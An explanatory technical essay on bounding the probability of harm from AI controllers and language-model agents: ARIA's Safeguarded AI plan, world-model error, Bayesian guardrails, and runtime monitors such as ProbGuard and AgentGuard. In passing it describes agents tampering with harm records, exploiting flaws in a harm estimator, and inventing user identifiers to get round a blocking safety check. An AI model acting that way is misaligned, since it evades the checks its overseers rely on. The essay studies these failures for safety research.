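The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, runs a programme to develop guaranteed-safe methods. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), includes a type of claim that whenever condition A is true at one time, the probability of condition B at a later time lies within a given range. This is close to a bound from every reachable state. The plan's main example of a safety specification instead limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

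*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, keeps this idea. Its specifications consist of claims in probabilistic temporal logic and counterfactual queries. One example is a limit on the probability of harm relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing.

To apply this to the server cluster, we need to know what happens without the agent. Suppose that an idle agent lets the cluster degrade with probability 0.03 per step, and that a degraded cluster comes to harm with probability 0.04 per step and never recovers. The probability of harm within three steps is then 0.003516, compared with 0.000414 under the standard policy, so on average the agent prevents far more harm than it causes.

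A single PCTL formula cannot express even this comparison of averages. The operator P compares one probability with a constant, and it refers either to one fixed policy or to all policies. It cannot subtract one policy's result from another's. An engineer can run two checks and compare the numbers instead.

Dalrymple's specification concerns people who are harmed with the agent and would have been safe without it, so two averages are not enough to express it. Two clusters can have identical transition tables but differ in how much harm the agent causes. In the first, every run that ends in harm under the agent would also have ended in harm without it, because the same disk fails either way. In the second, the recovery procedure destroys the data, and every such run would have been harmless without the agent. The probability that the agent causes harm within three steps is 0 in the first cluster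 and 0.000414 in the second. A PCTL formula has the same truth value in both, because its truth depends only on the transition table, the labels and the starting state. Therefore, no PCTL formula about the original model can state the limit Dalrymple wants.

The modeller can solve this by enlarging the model. Each state becomes a pair, with the real cluster in one half and an imaginary cluster with an idle agent in the other, and the same chance events drive both. The label "caused" then marks the pairs in which only the real cluster has come to harm, and the formula

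P≤p [ F[T,T] caused ]

limits the probability of such a pair at step T. A time bound of F≤T would be wrong here, because it would also count runs in which the idle cluster comes to harm slightly later but still within the horizon. The modeller has to decide which chance events the two halves share. Records of real runs cannot settle this, because each run happens either with the agent or without it. Dalrymple accordingly treats counterfactual queries as an addition to the specification language.

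The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is doing nothing, an agent that watches a disk fail and does not intervene causes no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues outline another definition, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a "default" level and some alternative would have led to a better one. Under this definition, the passive agent causes harm if the default is a working service. A do-nothing baseline can also be too lenient when things would go badly without the agent. Fast maintenance with recovery leads to harm with probability 0.00203, which is less than 0.003516 but about twice a bound of 0.001.

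### A change of course at ARIA

The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI controller act only after checking a proof that the controller meets its specification. AI models would help to write the world model, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part because it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. Ammann reports that the £18 million for that work went to mathematical tools instead, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

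The programme then cancelled a planned funding call for physical systems under software control, such as power grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. This change makes modelling easier, because engineers know far more about how a program executes than about how a city uses electricity. Physical systems remain a later goal, but the programme is due to end in late 2027. For now, its main focus is no longer computing a probability of harm for an AI controller in a physical environment, which is the most important test for harm thresholds.

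### Model error over a horizon

A footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues gives a simple way to account for errors in the world model. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably meets a specification over n steps in the model, we should believe that it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Model error can therefore cost up to

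1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 3, this is 0.0030, seven times the 0.000414 that the model checker computes for the cluster.

Because the cluster's model is itself probabilistic, we have to define what it means for it to be wrong. One way is to assume that the next state follows the table with probability 1 − ε and that otherwise anything can happen. In the worst case, every departure from the table leads to harm. If q is the modelled probability of harm within n steps, the real probability is then at most

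1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ × (1 − q)

For ε = 0.001 and the standard policy, the results are:

| Horizon | Harm in the model | Some departure from the model | Harm in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000414 | 0.0030 | 0.0034 |
| 10 | 0.00192 | 0.0100 | 0.0119 |
| 100 | 0.0211 | 0.0952 | 0.114 |
| 1,000 | 0.193 | 0.632 | 0.703 |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time therefore cannot support a bound of 0.001, even for three steps. That bound requires ε to be below 0.0002. By the rule for harm-free runs, engineers would need to observe about 15,300 steps without a departure from the model to support such a value with 95% confidence. They would also need to recognize departures. An event that the table rules out is easy to recognize as one, but a single unexpected failure may be due to chance.

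The worst case is pessimistic, because many departures from the model are harmless. If only one in ten leads to harm, model error over three steps adds only about 0.0003 to the harm bound. Justifying that fraction requires evidence from outside the model, because the model contains no information about events it leaves out.

The formula also assumes that the limit ε holds at every step, whatever has happened before. If it holds only on average for each step, errors at different steps could occur in different runs, and the probability of at least one error could be as high as n × ε. The difference is negligible over three steps, but over 1,000 steps it raises the maximum probability from 63% to 100%.

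A more serious difficulty is that ε depends on what the agent does. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor. Its learned world model rates a rarely visited shortcut as safe, so the robot prefers it, but forklifts use the shortcut and were absent from the model's training data. An error rate measured in the main corridor does not apply to the shortcut. An agent that uses a flawed model to find the best route will often pick one that the model's errors make look better than it is.

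Delgrange proposes to estimate the model's error continuously wherever the agent operates, and use the estimate to limit how far ahead the agent may plan. For example, if model error may contribute at most 0.01 to the risk, an ε of 0.001 allows a horizon of ten steps, and an ε of 0.005 only two. In the warehouse, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data about it.

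Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest running the system for shorter, fixed periods, after which it would have to pass verification again or else shut down or switch to a safe mode. This makes each check easier but does not by itself lower the risk over a year, because the errors of the separate periods add up. It helps if engineers use the breaks to compare the world model with what happened and correct it.

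### Ranges instead of single probabilities

The error rate ε is the same for every part of the model, but engineers often trust some of the model's numbers more than others. An interval MDP can express this by giving each transition probability a range instead of a single value. Interval MDPs are a special case of the world models Dalrymple and colleagues define, which allow a set of distributions for each state and action.

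Suppose the engineers are unsure how often recovery ends in harm. They replace the probability of 0.02 with a range of 0.01 to 0.03, and give the probability of returning to Normal a range of 0.89 to 0.91. The probability of staying in Degraded remains 0.08.

To find the highest probability of harm, the model checker runs the usual recursion but also picks the worst values within the ranges. It first gives each possible next state the lowest probability in its range. For recovery, these add up to 0.98. It then assigns the remaining 0.02 to the most dangerous next states, as far as their ranges allow. Here, all of it goes to Harm, so the row becomes 0.89, 0.08 and 0.03. The recursion gives

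N(2) = 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003

D(2) = 0.08 × 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.0324

N(3) = 0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 0.0324 = 0.000621

A bound of 0.0005 holds for the original table, where the result was 0.000414. It is not guaranteed for the interval MDP, because some values in the ranges satisfy it (the most favourable give 0.000207) and others violate it. A bound of 0.001 holds for the original table and for all values in the ranges.

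It can be more useful to calculate how wrong the world model can be before a bound fails. If recovery ends in harm with probability h, and any change in h is offset by the probability of returning to Normal, the risk over three steps is 0.0207 × h. The bound of 0.0005 therefore holds up to h = 0.024, and the bound of 0.001 up to h = 0.048.

Errors in successive steps of a route to harm multiply. If careful maintenance also degrades the cluster with probability 0.015 instead of 0.01, the three-step risk rises to 0.00093. Each of the two probabilities is 50% higher than in the original table, and the resulting risk is more than twice the original.

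Engineers need evidence to set the ranges. Suppose the true probability that recovery ends in harm is 0.02. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is at most 0.03, engineers would typically need records of about 850 recovery attempts, 17 of which had ended in permanent data loss. Nobody would want to collect such data for worse harms, so engineers have to base the range on simulations, near misses or expert judgment.

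Ranges also do not reveal missing transitions. The table has no direct transition from Normal to Harm, so an interval MDP built around it will normally keep that probability at exactly 0. An engineer can instead allow every state to lead to Harm with an extra probability of up to 0.001. The three-step result is then 0.0034, the same as with the error rate ε.

Delgrange describes safe policy improvement, a related method from reinforcement learning. The program keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it can certify an improvement in all of them. Existing algorithms need a lot of data and work only for fairly small systems.

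He also proposes that language models write new world models as PRISM programs when an agent meets an unfamiliar situation. A model checker would test each program against the specification and return counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise the program. This can expose inconsistencies, but a consistent program can still describe the warehouse wrongly, and only the experience that the agent collects afterwards can correct that.

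### A bound over many theories

An interval does not distinguish between the values in its range, although the data may strongly favour some of them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds that use this information. It starts from a list of theories, each a complete world model, and gives each theory a prior weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the weights of the theories that predicted the data well, and the updated weights are called posterior weights.

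Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm can go wrong if the member who is right is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate is always safe, but it lets the most implausible member decide. They therefore take the highest estimate among the members who are still plausible.

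To decide who is plausible, they rank the theories by posterior weight and choose a small number α. A theory stays on the list if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate on the list. This holds at all times and for every action under consideration, even if the agent's own choices influence the data.

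Each theory can be a version of the server cluster's table, and the estimate can be the probability of harm within three steps. Suppose there are three theories about recovery, each of which began with a prior weight of at least 0.1:

| Harm per recovery attempt | Posterior weight | Harm within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.000414 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.001035 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00621 |

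The weighted average of the last column is 0.00053, which is within a bound of 0.001. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.005. With α = 0.004, all three theories stay on the list, so the guaranteed limit is 0.00621, which exceeds the bound.

After three more recovery attempts without harm, the most pessimistic theory drops off the list and the bound falls to 0.001035, which is still slightly too high. It takes 104 harmless attempts in all to remove the middle theory. Even if the most optimistic theory is right, the chance of 104 harmless attempts in a row is only 12%, so at least one attempt will probably cause harm before the bound is low enough.

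Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source. After enough data, using only the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and estimated harm is sufficient. In the example, this is the most optimistic theory, whose estimate of 0.000414 is below the average. The theorem gives no figure for how much data is enough, so a low estimate like this gives no assurance early on.

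One test of the bounds used a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown rewards. If a reward is above a certain level, the game "explodes" and ends. A guardrail blocks any option whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a threshold. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. The game has 1,024 equally weighted theories, so a 95% guarantee requires a very cautious α, below 0.00005. Intermediate values of α gave more useful behaviour, but the theorem does not cover them.

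One guardrail in the experiment used the true theory. Explosions were still frequent at a threshold of 0.1 because the threshold applies to each action separately. As Bengio and colleagues note, 25 actions with a risk of 0.1 each lead to harm with probability 0.93. Shields that limit the risk of each action have the same problem. Estimating harm over the whole remaining horizon, as in the table above, would address it, but the theories would then also have to predict the agent's later choices.

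The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the original list with a prior weight above zero, and choosing α requires knowing a lower limit for that weight. If no theory includes the command that deletes the backups, the posterior weights will settle on theories that fit the observed data but all give that command no chance of causing harm. Bengio and colleagues list several other open problems, including how to compute the weights for realistic models and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a neural network that estimates the bound.

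### The dispute over world models

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone can supply an adequate model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, names two critiques as the most substantial: the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson.

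Part of the dispute is about the word "guaranteed". Dickson wrote that most advocates believe in proofs that can effectively guarantee a failure rate of 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach does not depend on this, because the specification may contain probabilities of harm. His reply is consistent with the 2024 definition, which allows an upper bound on the probability of failure. But it does not answer the objection about models, because a proof that harm has a probability of at most 0.001 depends on the world model just as much as a proof that harm is impossible.

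Missing actions are a known problem in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by manipulating hardware that the proofs assumed would work correctly. They propose extending the proofs to chips and sensors with verified physical properties. This closes known gaps, but each extension relies on a new model that may have its own gaps.

Labels can also fail. A proxy such as permanent data loss may match people's judgment of harm well in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimizes against the proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues identify this as Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate. Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. A theory in which harm means actual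 damage and one in which it means recorded damage make the same predictions until the agent first tampers, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, both will probably stay on the list. If tampering itself counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes everything people might do. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behaviour as a set of possibilities without probabilities, like the choices in an MDP, and verifying the specification for all of them. This is sound, but it can make the bound useless. Suppose the server agent needs an operator's permission to overwrite a backup, and overwriting it always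 causes harm. If the operator may respond in any way, the model includes an operator who always agrees, and Pmax is 1. Assuming operators approve at most one such request in a thousand would give a much tighter bound, but this assumption is an empirical claim about how people respond to this agent, which may be unusually persuasive.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the general objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Second, an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

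The last reply is the most convincing, because an engineer who relies on testing also assumes that the future will resemble the tests, and a regulator can inspect a transition table more easily than that assumption. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because a verifier needs a model that covers everything the system might do, while the system needs an accurate model only of the plan it carries out. The system's model may also be inside a neural network that nobody can audit. The reply about uncertainty covers doubts the modellers have thought of, such as the range for recovery, but not an action that never occurred to them.

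Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismissed useful sound overapproximations as "risible". The commenter welcomed the plan to monitor systems for anomalies while they run, but thought it pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were about the world, but a guarantee relative to a model holds only if the model is accurate, and a monitor checks whether it still is. If the monitor detected nine out of ten departures from the server cluster's model in time to prevent harm, the amount that model error adds to the harm bound over three steps would fall from 0.0030 to about 0.0003. The system would also need a safe way to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, so they require a trustworthy backup.

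The two sides disagree less about narrow domains. Dalrymple's plan restricted early demonstrations to problems that scientists already understand well and that do not depend too sensitively on initial conditions. A reader who shared most of the objections on the post still thought that AI could help improve software security, and ARIA has since moved its funding to that area.

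## Language-model agents as Markov models

The agent that maintains the server cluster could well be a language model with access to a command line. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far, including the instructions, the conversation and the output of earlier commands.

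This does not strictly violate the Markov assumption, because if the state is the entire text, the next state depends only on the present one. The chain is also finite, since a language model can only take in a limited length of text, but it is far too large to use. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a prompt has about 3 × 10²² five-token continuations. Researchers have therefore either dropped the unlikely texts or grouped all texts into a few broad situations.

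### A finite tree of tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that leaves out unlikely texts. It starts from a prompt and runs the language model to get the probabilities of the next token. It keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has kept k tokens. It repeats this for each text it has kept, up to L new tokens. The probability of the dropped tokens goes to a terminal state, where the text ends. Every state in the resulting tree is a different text, so the tree grows exponentially with L.

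PCTL has no means of describing text, so the user supplies a function that turns each text into a whole number, such as a sentiment score or a count of gendered words. Storm then checks formulas about these numbers. For example,

P=? [ F (step = 5 ∧ similarity > 90) ]

gives the probability that the text closely matches a protected passage after five tokens. Some of the results are:

| Prompt | Outcome | Language model | States | Probability |
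|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lolita, light of my life," | copies the novel | Gemma-2B | 1,843 | 0.06 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | copies the novel | Gemma-7B | 1,823 | 0.33 |
| "The player won because" | male-leaning text | Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| "The player won because" | female-leaning text | Mistral-7B | 260,351 | 0.0030 |
| "The player won because" | male-leaning text | Llama-2-7b | 188,108 | 0.0003 |

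Building and checking the tree for male-leaning text from Mistral-7B took more than 13 hours, for five tokens.

The cut can leave out much of the probability. If k tokens are always enough to reach α, the tree keeps at least α^L of the total. The copying test used α = 0.9 and five tokens, so it may have dropped up to 41%. The gender test used α = 0.8 and may have dropped up to 67%, and a readability test with α = 0.6 and ten tokens may have dropped more than 99%. The loss can be greater if k stops the selection before it reaches α.

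The program does not count dropped texts as copying or as gendered, so these results are lower bounds. The figure of 0.33 for Gemma-7B refutes an upper bound of 0.1, but the figure of 0.0003 for Llama-2-7b does not support an upper bound of 0.001. To support an upper bound, the program would have to count the dropped texts as harm, as partial exploration does with unexplored states. For a bound of 0.001, it could then drop only about 0.0002 of the probability at each token in a five-token answer, or two in a million at each token in a 500-token answer.

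On Gemma-2B, with two tokens and α = 0.9, lowering k from 32,000 to 9 reduced the tree from 9,637 states to 499 and the probability of male-leaning text from 0.005 to 0.004.

The cut leaves out nothing that the deployed system could generate if that system makes the same cut. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. Gross and colleagues considered rescaling but kept the terminal states to stay close to the language model's own probabilities.

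A more serious limit is that each result applies to a single prompt. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with near-synonyms, the probability of male-leaning text was much higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock". An agent's prompt also changes after every command, because the command's output is added to it. A tree for the server agent would need a branch for every output the command line might return.

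### A chain learned from traces

*ProbGuard*, which first appeared as *Pro2Guard* (2025), groups texts and situations instead. A domain expert writes a few yes-or-no conditions, and the answers make up the state. For a household robot, the conditions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. Three conditions give at most eight states, and the expert removes the impossible ones.

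A trace, the record of one run, then becomes a sequence of these states, and the program counts the moves between them. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 steps and turned the stove on at 31 of them, so the estimated probability of this move is 31/184, or about 0.17.

Plain counting gives a probability of 0 to any move that never occurred in the traces. The program therefore adds 1 to the count of every move that the expert considers possible:

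P(s, s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s))

where n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the number of all recorded moves from s, and k(s) is the number of possible moves from s. Statisticians call this Laplace smoothing.

Suppose a log of the server cluster under the standard policy contains 1,000 steps in Normal, ten of which led to Degraded. It also contains 11 steps in Degraded, ten of which led back to Normal and none to Harm. Such a log is not unusual, because 11 recovery attempts in a row avoid harm with probability 0.80. Plain counting gives a harm probability of 0 at every horizon. With smoothing, the estimated probability of harm is 1/14 for each recovery attempt and 0.0017 within three steps from Normal, about four times the true value of 0.000414.

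Smoothing can underestimate the probability of harm. A log ten times as long has about an 11% chance of still containing no harm, and in that case the three-step estimate falls to 0.00019, less than half the true value. For both logs, the smoothed probability of harm per recovery attempt is only about a third of the 95% upper confidence bound from the same data.

### The query that runs while the agent works

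At each decision, the monitor determines the current state and looks up the result of

P=? [ G ¬unsafe ]

which is the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state from there. If the result is below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes. PRISM can calculate the results for all states in advance because the chain does not change during the run. This reduced the average delay in the household tests from about 430 milliseconds per decision to less than 50.

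The query has no horizon, although *ProbGuard* also allows a version with one. This unbounded query suits tasks that end, such as cooking a meal. In the server cluster, harm is certain to happen eventually, so the query would return 0 in both Normal and Degraded, and the monitor would intervene at every step.

The household tests used simulated tasks and an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt, which the agent was free to ignore. The results were:

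| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness and prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs. A threshold of 0.9 is meant to limit the probability of a violation to 0.1, but 14% of the runs with warnings were unsafe. A likely reason is that the monitor can only advise the agent. In addition, the chain describes how the agent behaves without warnings, so its probabilities no longer quite apply once a warning changes the prompt.

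A second set of tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that contains neural networks but no language model, to show that the method does not depend on the type of agent. In all seven scenarios, the monitor gave a warning before the car broke a traffic rule or crashed. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave warnings 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. With θ = 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised a false alarm on every safe run.

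These thresholds are far from a typical harm limit. With θ = 0.3, the monitor intervenes only when the predicted probability of a violation is above 0.7. A bound of 0.001 on that probability corresponds to θ = 0.999.

### How many traces a guarantee needs

*ProbGuard* includes a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) theorem. If the program collects enough traces, the probability computed from the learned chain is within ε of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 traces each. The experiments used 30, so none of the tested chains has the guarantee. The stated aim was to find out whether the warnings are useful with a realistic amount of data.

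The number of traces needed depends on how strongly small errors in the table affect the final result. For example, the machine on which value iteration stopped too early nearly always stays in the same state and has a 0.4 probability of eventual harm. Overestimating its per-step harm probability by one in ten million raises the result to 0.45. The learned driving chains are similar, because the car stays in the same state at more than 99.9% of steps. Small errors there can grow by a factor of 10 million or more, and the required number of samples grows with the square of this factor.

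For driving, *ProbGuard* therefore uses plain counting and a weaker theorem, which needs only 185 to 1,016 traces. It covers only the property that the monitor checks, and it assumes that moves absent from the traces are impossible. A horizon of T steps would be another remedy. If each row of the table has at most η of its probability in the wrong place, the result is wrong by at most T × η, however rarely the state changes.

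An error of up to 0.1 is too large for most harm thresholds. Reducing the maximum error to ε = 0.001 would require about 1.8 million traces, according to the general formula for simulated runs.

### A model that grows with the agent's work

*ProbGuard* finishes learning its model before the agent starts work, while *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that keeps learning as the agent runs. The developer defines the states and actions, and each tool call adds one transition to the log. A background program updates the probabilities, writes the model in PRISM's language and periodically rechecks it with Storm. If a result crosses a threshold the user has set, the program can raise an alert or trigger an automatic response.

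The model is an MDP, in which the agent's tool calls are the actions and their results are random. Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". The monitor computes Pmax for a successful fix, the minimum expected number of cycles until the agent finishes, and

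Pmax=? [ G ¬write_fix ]

which is the highest probability that the agent never writes a fix at all. None of these queries has a horizon. The paper presents a proof of concept, with no measurements of how accurate the predictions are and no statistical guarantee.

Koohestani proposes using Pmax to predict whether the agent will succeed, but Pmax assumes the agent makes the best possible choices. Suppose the agent searches the code 75% of the time, which leads to a fix with probability 0.2, and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time, which leads to a fix with probability 0.6. Pmax is 0.6, but this agent succeeds with probability 0.3. The minimum expected number of cycles has the same weakness, because it assumes the agent immediately leaves any loop it can, even if the agent actually keeps repeating it. Predicting what the agent will do requires the induced chain, which can also be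 built from the log because the log records how often the agent picks each tool.

For a harm threshold, the right measure is the maximum probability of harm over the agent's choices, which still applies if a new version of the language model prefers different tools. But with a tool such as "write a fix", the agent also decides what the fix contains. The probability that the tests pass afterwards then depends on the language model as much as on the software, so it can change with every new version of the model.

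Both monitors rely on people to define the states. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving them from the agent's execution traces instead. This saves work and may reveal distinctions that the developer missed, but it can only use distinctions that appear in the traces.

### A small literature

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Of the 38 studies they included, 13 use temporal logic, but only *ProbGuard* uses a probabilistic method. A repeat search in September found AgentGuard, which they name as the only other case of probabilistic model checking for agent plans.

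Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the monitor's early warnings as "very low", the lowest of four grades, because it comes from one study in two narrow domains. They also write that the household agent kept a completion rate of 80.4%, but that figure is a percentage of the unmonitored agent's completions. The actual rate was 47.74%.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), published since the May search, gives a method for bounding the probability of a harm, such as a data leak, from the error rates of an agent's safety checks. Suppose an agent leaks personal data only if two detectors both miss it, and their miss rates are 0.01 and 0.02. If the errors are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.0002. If the same unusual formatting confuses both detectors, the probability can be as high as 0.01. The method's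 upper bounds hold however the errors are correlated, so here it would give 0.01. The error rates have to come from tests.

### Histories that share a state

The Markov assumption can fail when texts are grouped into a few states. Two runs can be in the same state although the agent has read a malicious instruction in only one of them, and what the agent does next may depend on that instruction. *ProbGuard* lists this as a main threat to its results and notes that the PAC theorem does not cover it, because the theorem compares the learned chain with a true chain over the same states.

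Suppose that one run in ten begins with a misleading document. In those runs the agent causes harm with probability 0.01 per step, and in all other runs it causes none. If a chain uses a single state for every unharmed situation and is learned from many runs of up to 100 steps, it predicts harm within 100 steps with probability 0.064. The true average is 0.063, so the chain passes any test that compares averages. But it is useless as a monitor because it gives a risk of 0.064 at the start of every run, when the real risk is 0.63 with the document and 0 without it.

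The developer can solve this by adding a condition for whether the agent has read the document. But each extra condition can double the number of states, and the developer then has to make estimates for all of them from the same traces. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies which automata can describe an agent's interactions when its memory is limited. An agent that carries forward only a short summary of its work is easier to model than one that rereads its entire history.

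### Past traces and future tasks

Estimates from traces also assume that future tasks, users and model versions will resemble those in the log. *ProbGuard* samples its inputs uniformly by default, but a developer who knows the real distribution can sample from it instead. Neither option accounts for attackers, who search for the inputs most likely to succeed.

Koohestani proposes to handle such changes by continuing to learn. With plain counting, this can be slow. Suppose the server log contains 1,000 recovery attempts, 20 of which ended in harm, and an update to the language model then raises the true probability of harm from 0.02 to 0.2. The estimate would reach 0.1 only after another 800 attempts, about 160 of which would end in harm. Starting a new count with each version avoids the delay but discards the old evidence. *AgentGuard* also mentions learning algorithms designed for changing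 environments, which typically give recent data more weight and therefore base each estimate on fewer cases. *ProbGuard* leaves updates during operation to future work.

The monitor's interventions can also change the agent's behaviour. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a safety check blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the check blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers. Traces recorded without the check would contain few examples of these workarounds.

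Harms that never occurred in the traces are the hardest case. Smoothing gives them some probability only if the expert has defined a state for them and marked the move into it as possible. For example, the monitor would not register the deletion of the server cluster's backups unless a condition covered them. Koohestani acknowledges that runtime verification cannot prove anything about unobserved paths. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how developers validate agents, therefore treats monitors such as AgentGuard as local safeguards that need support from requirements, simulation and evidence fit for an audit.
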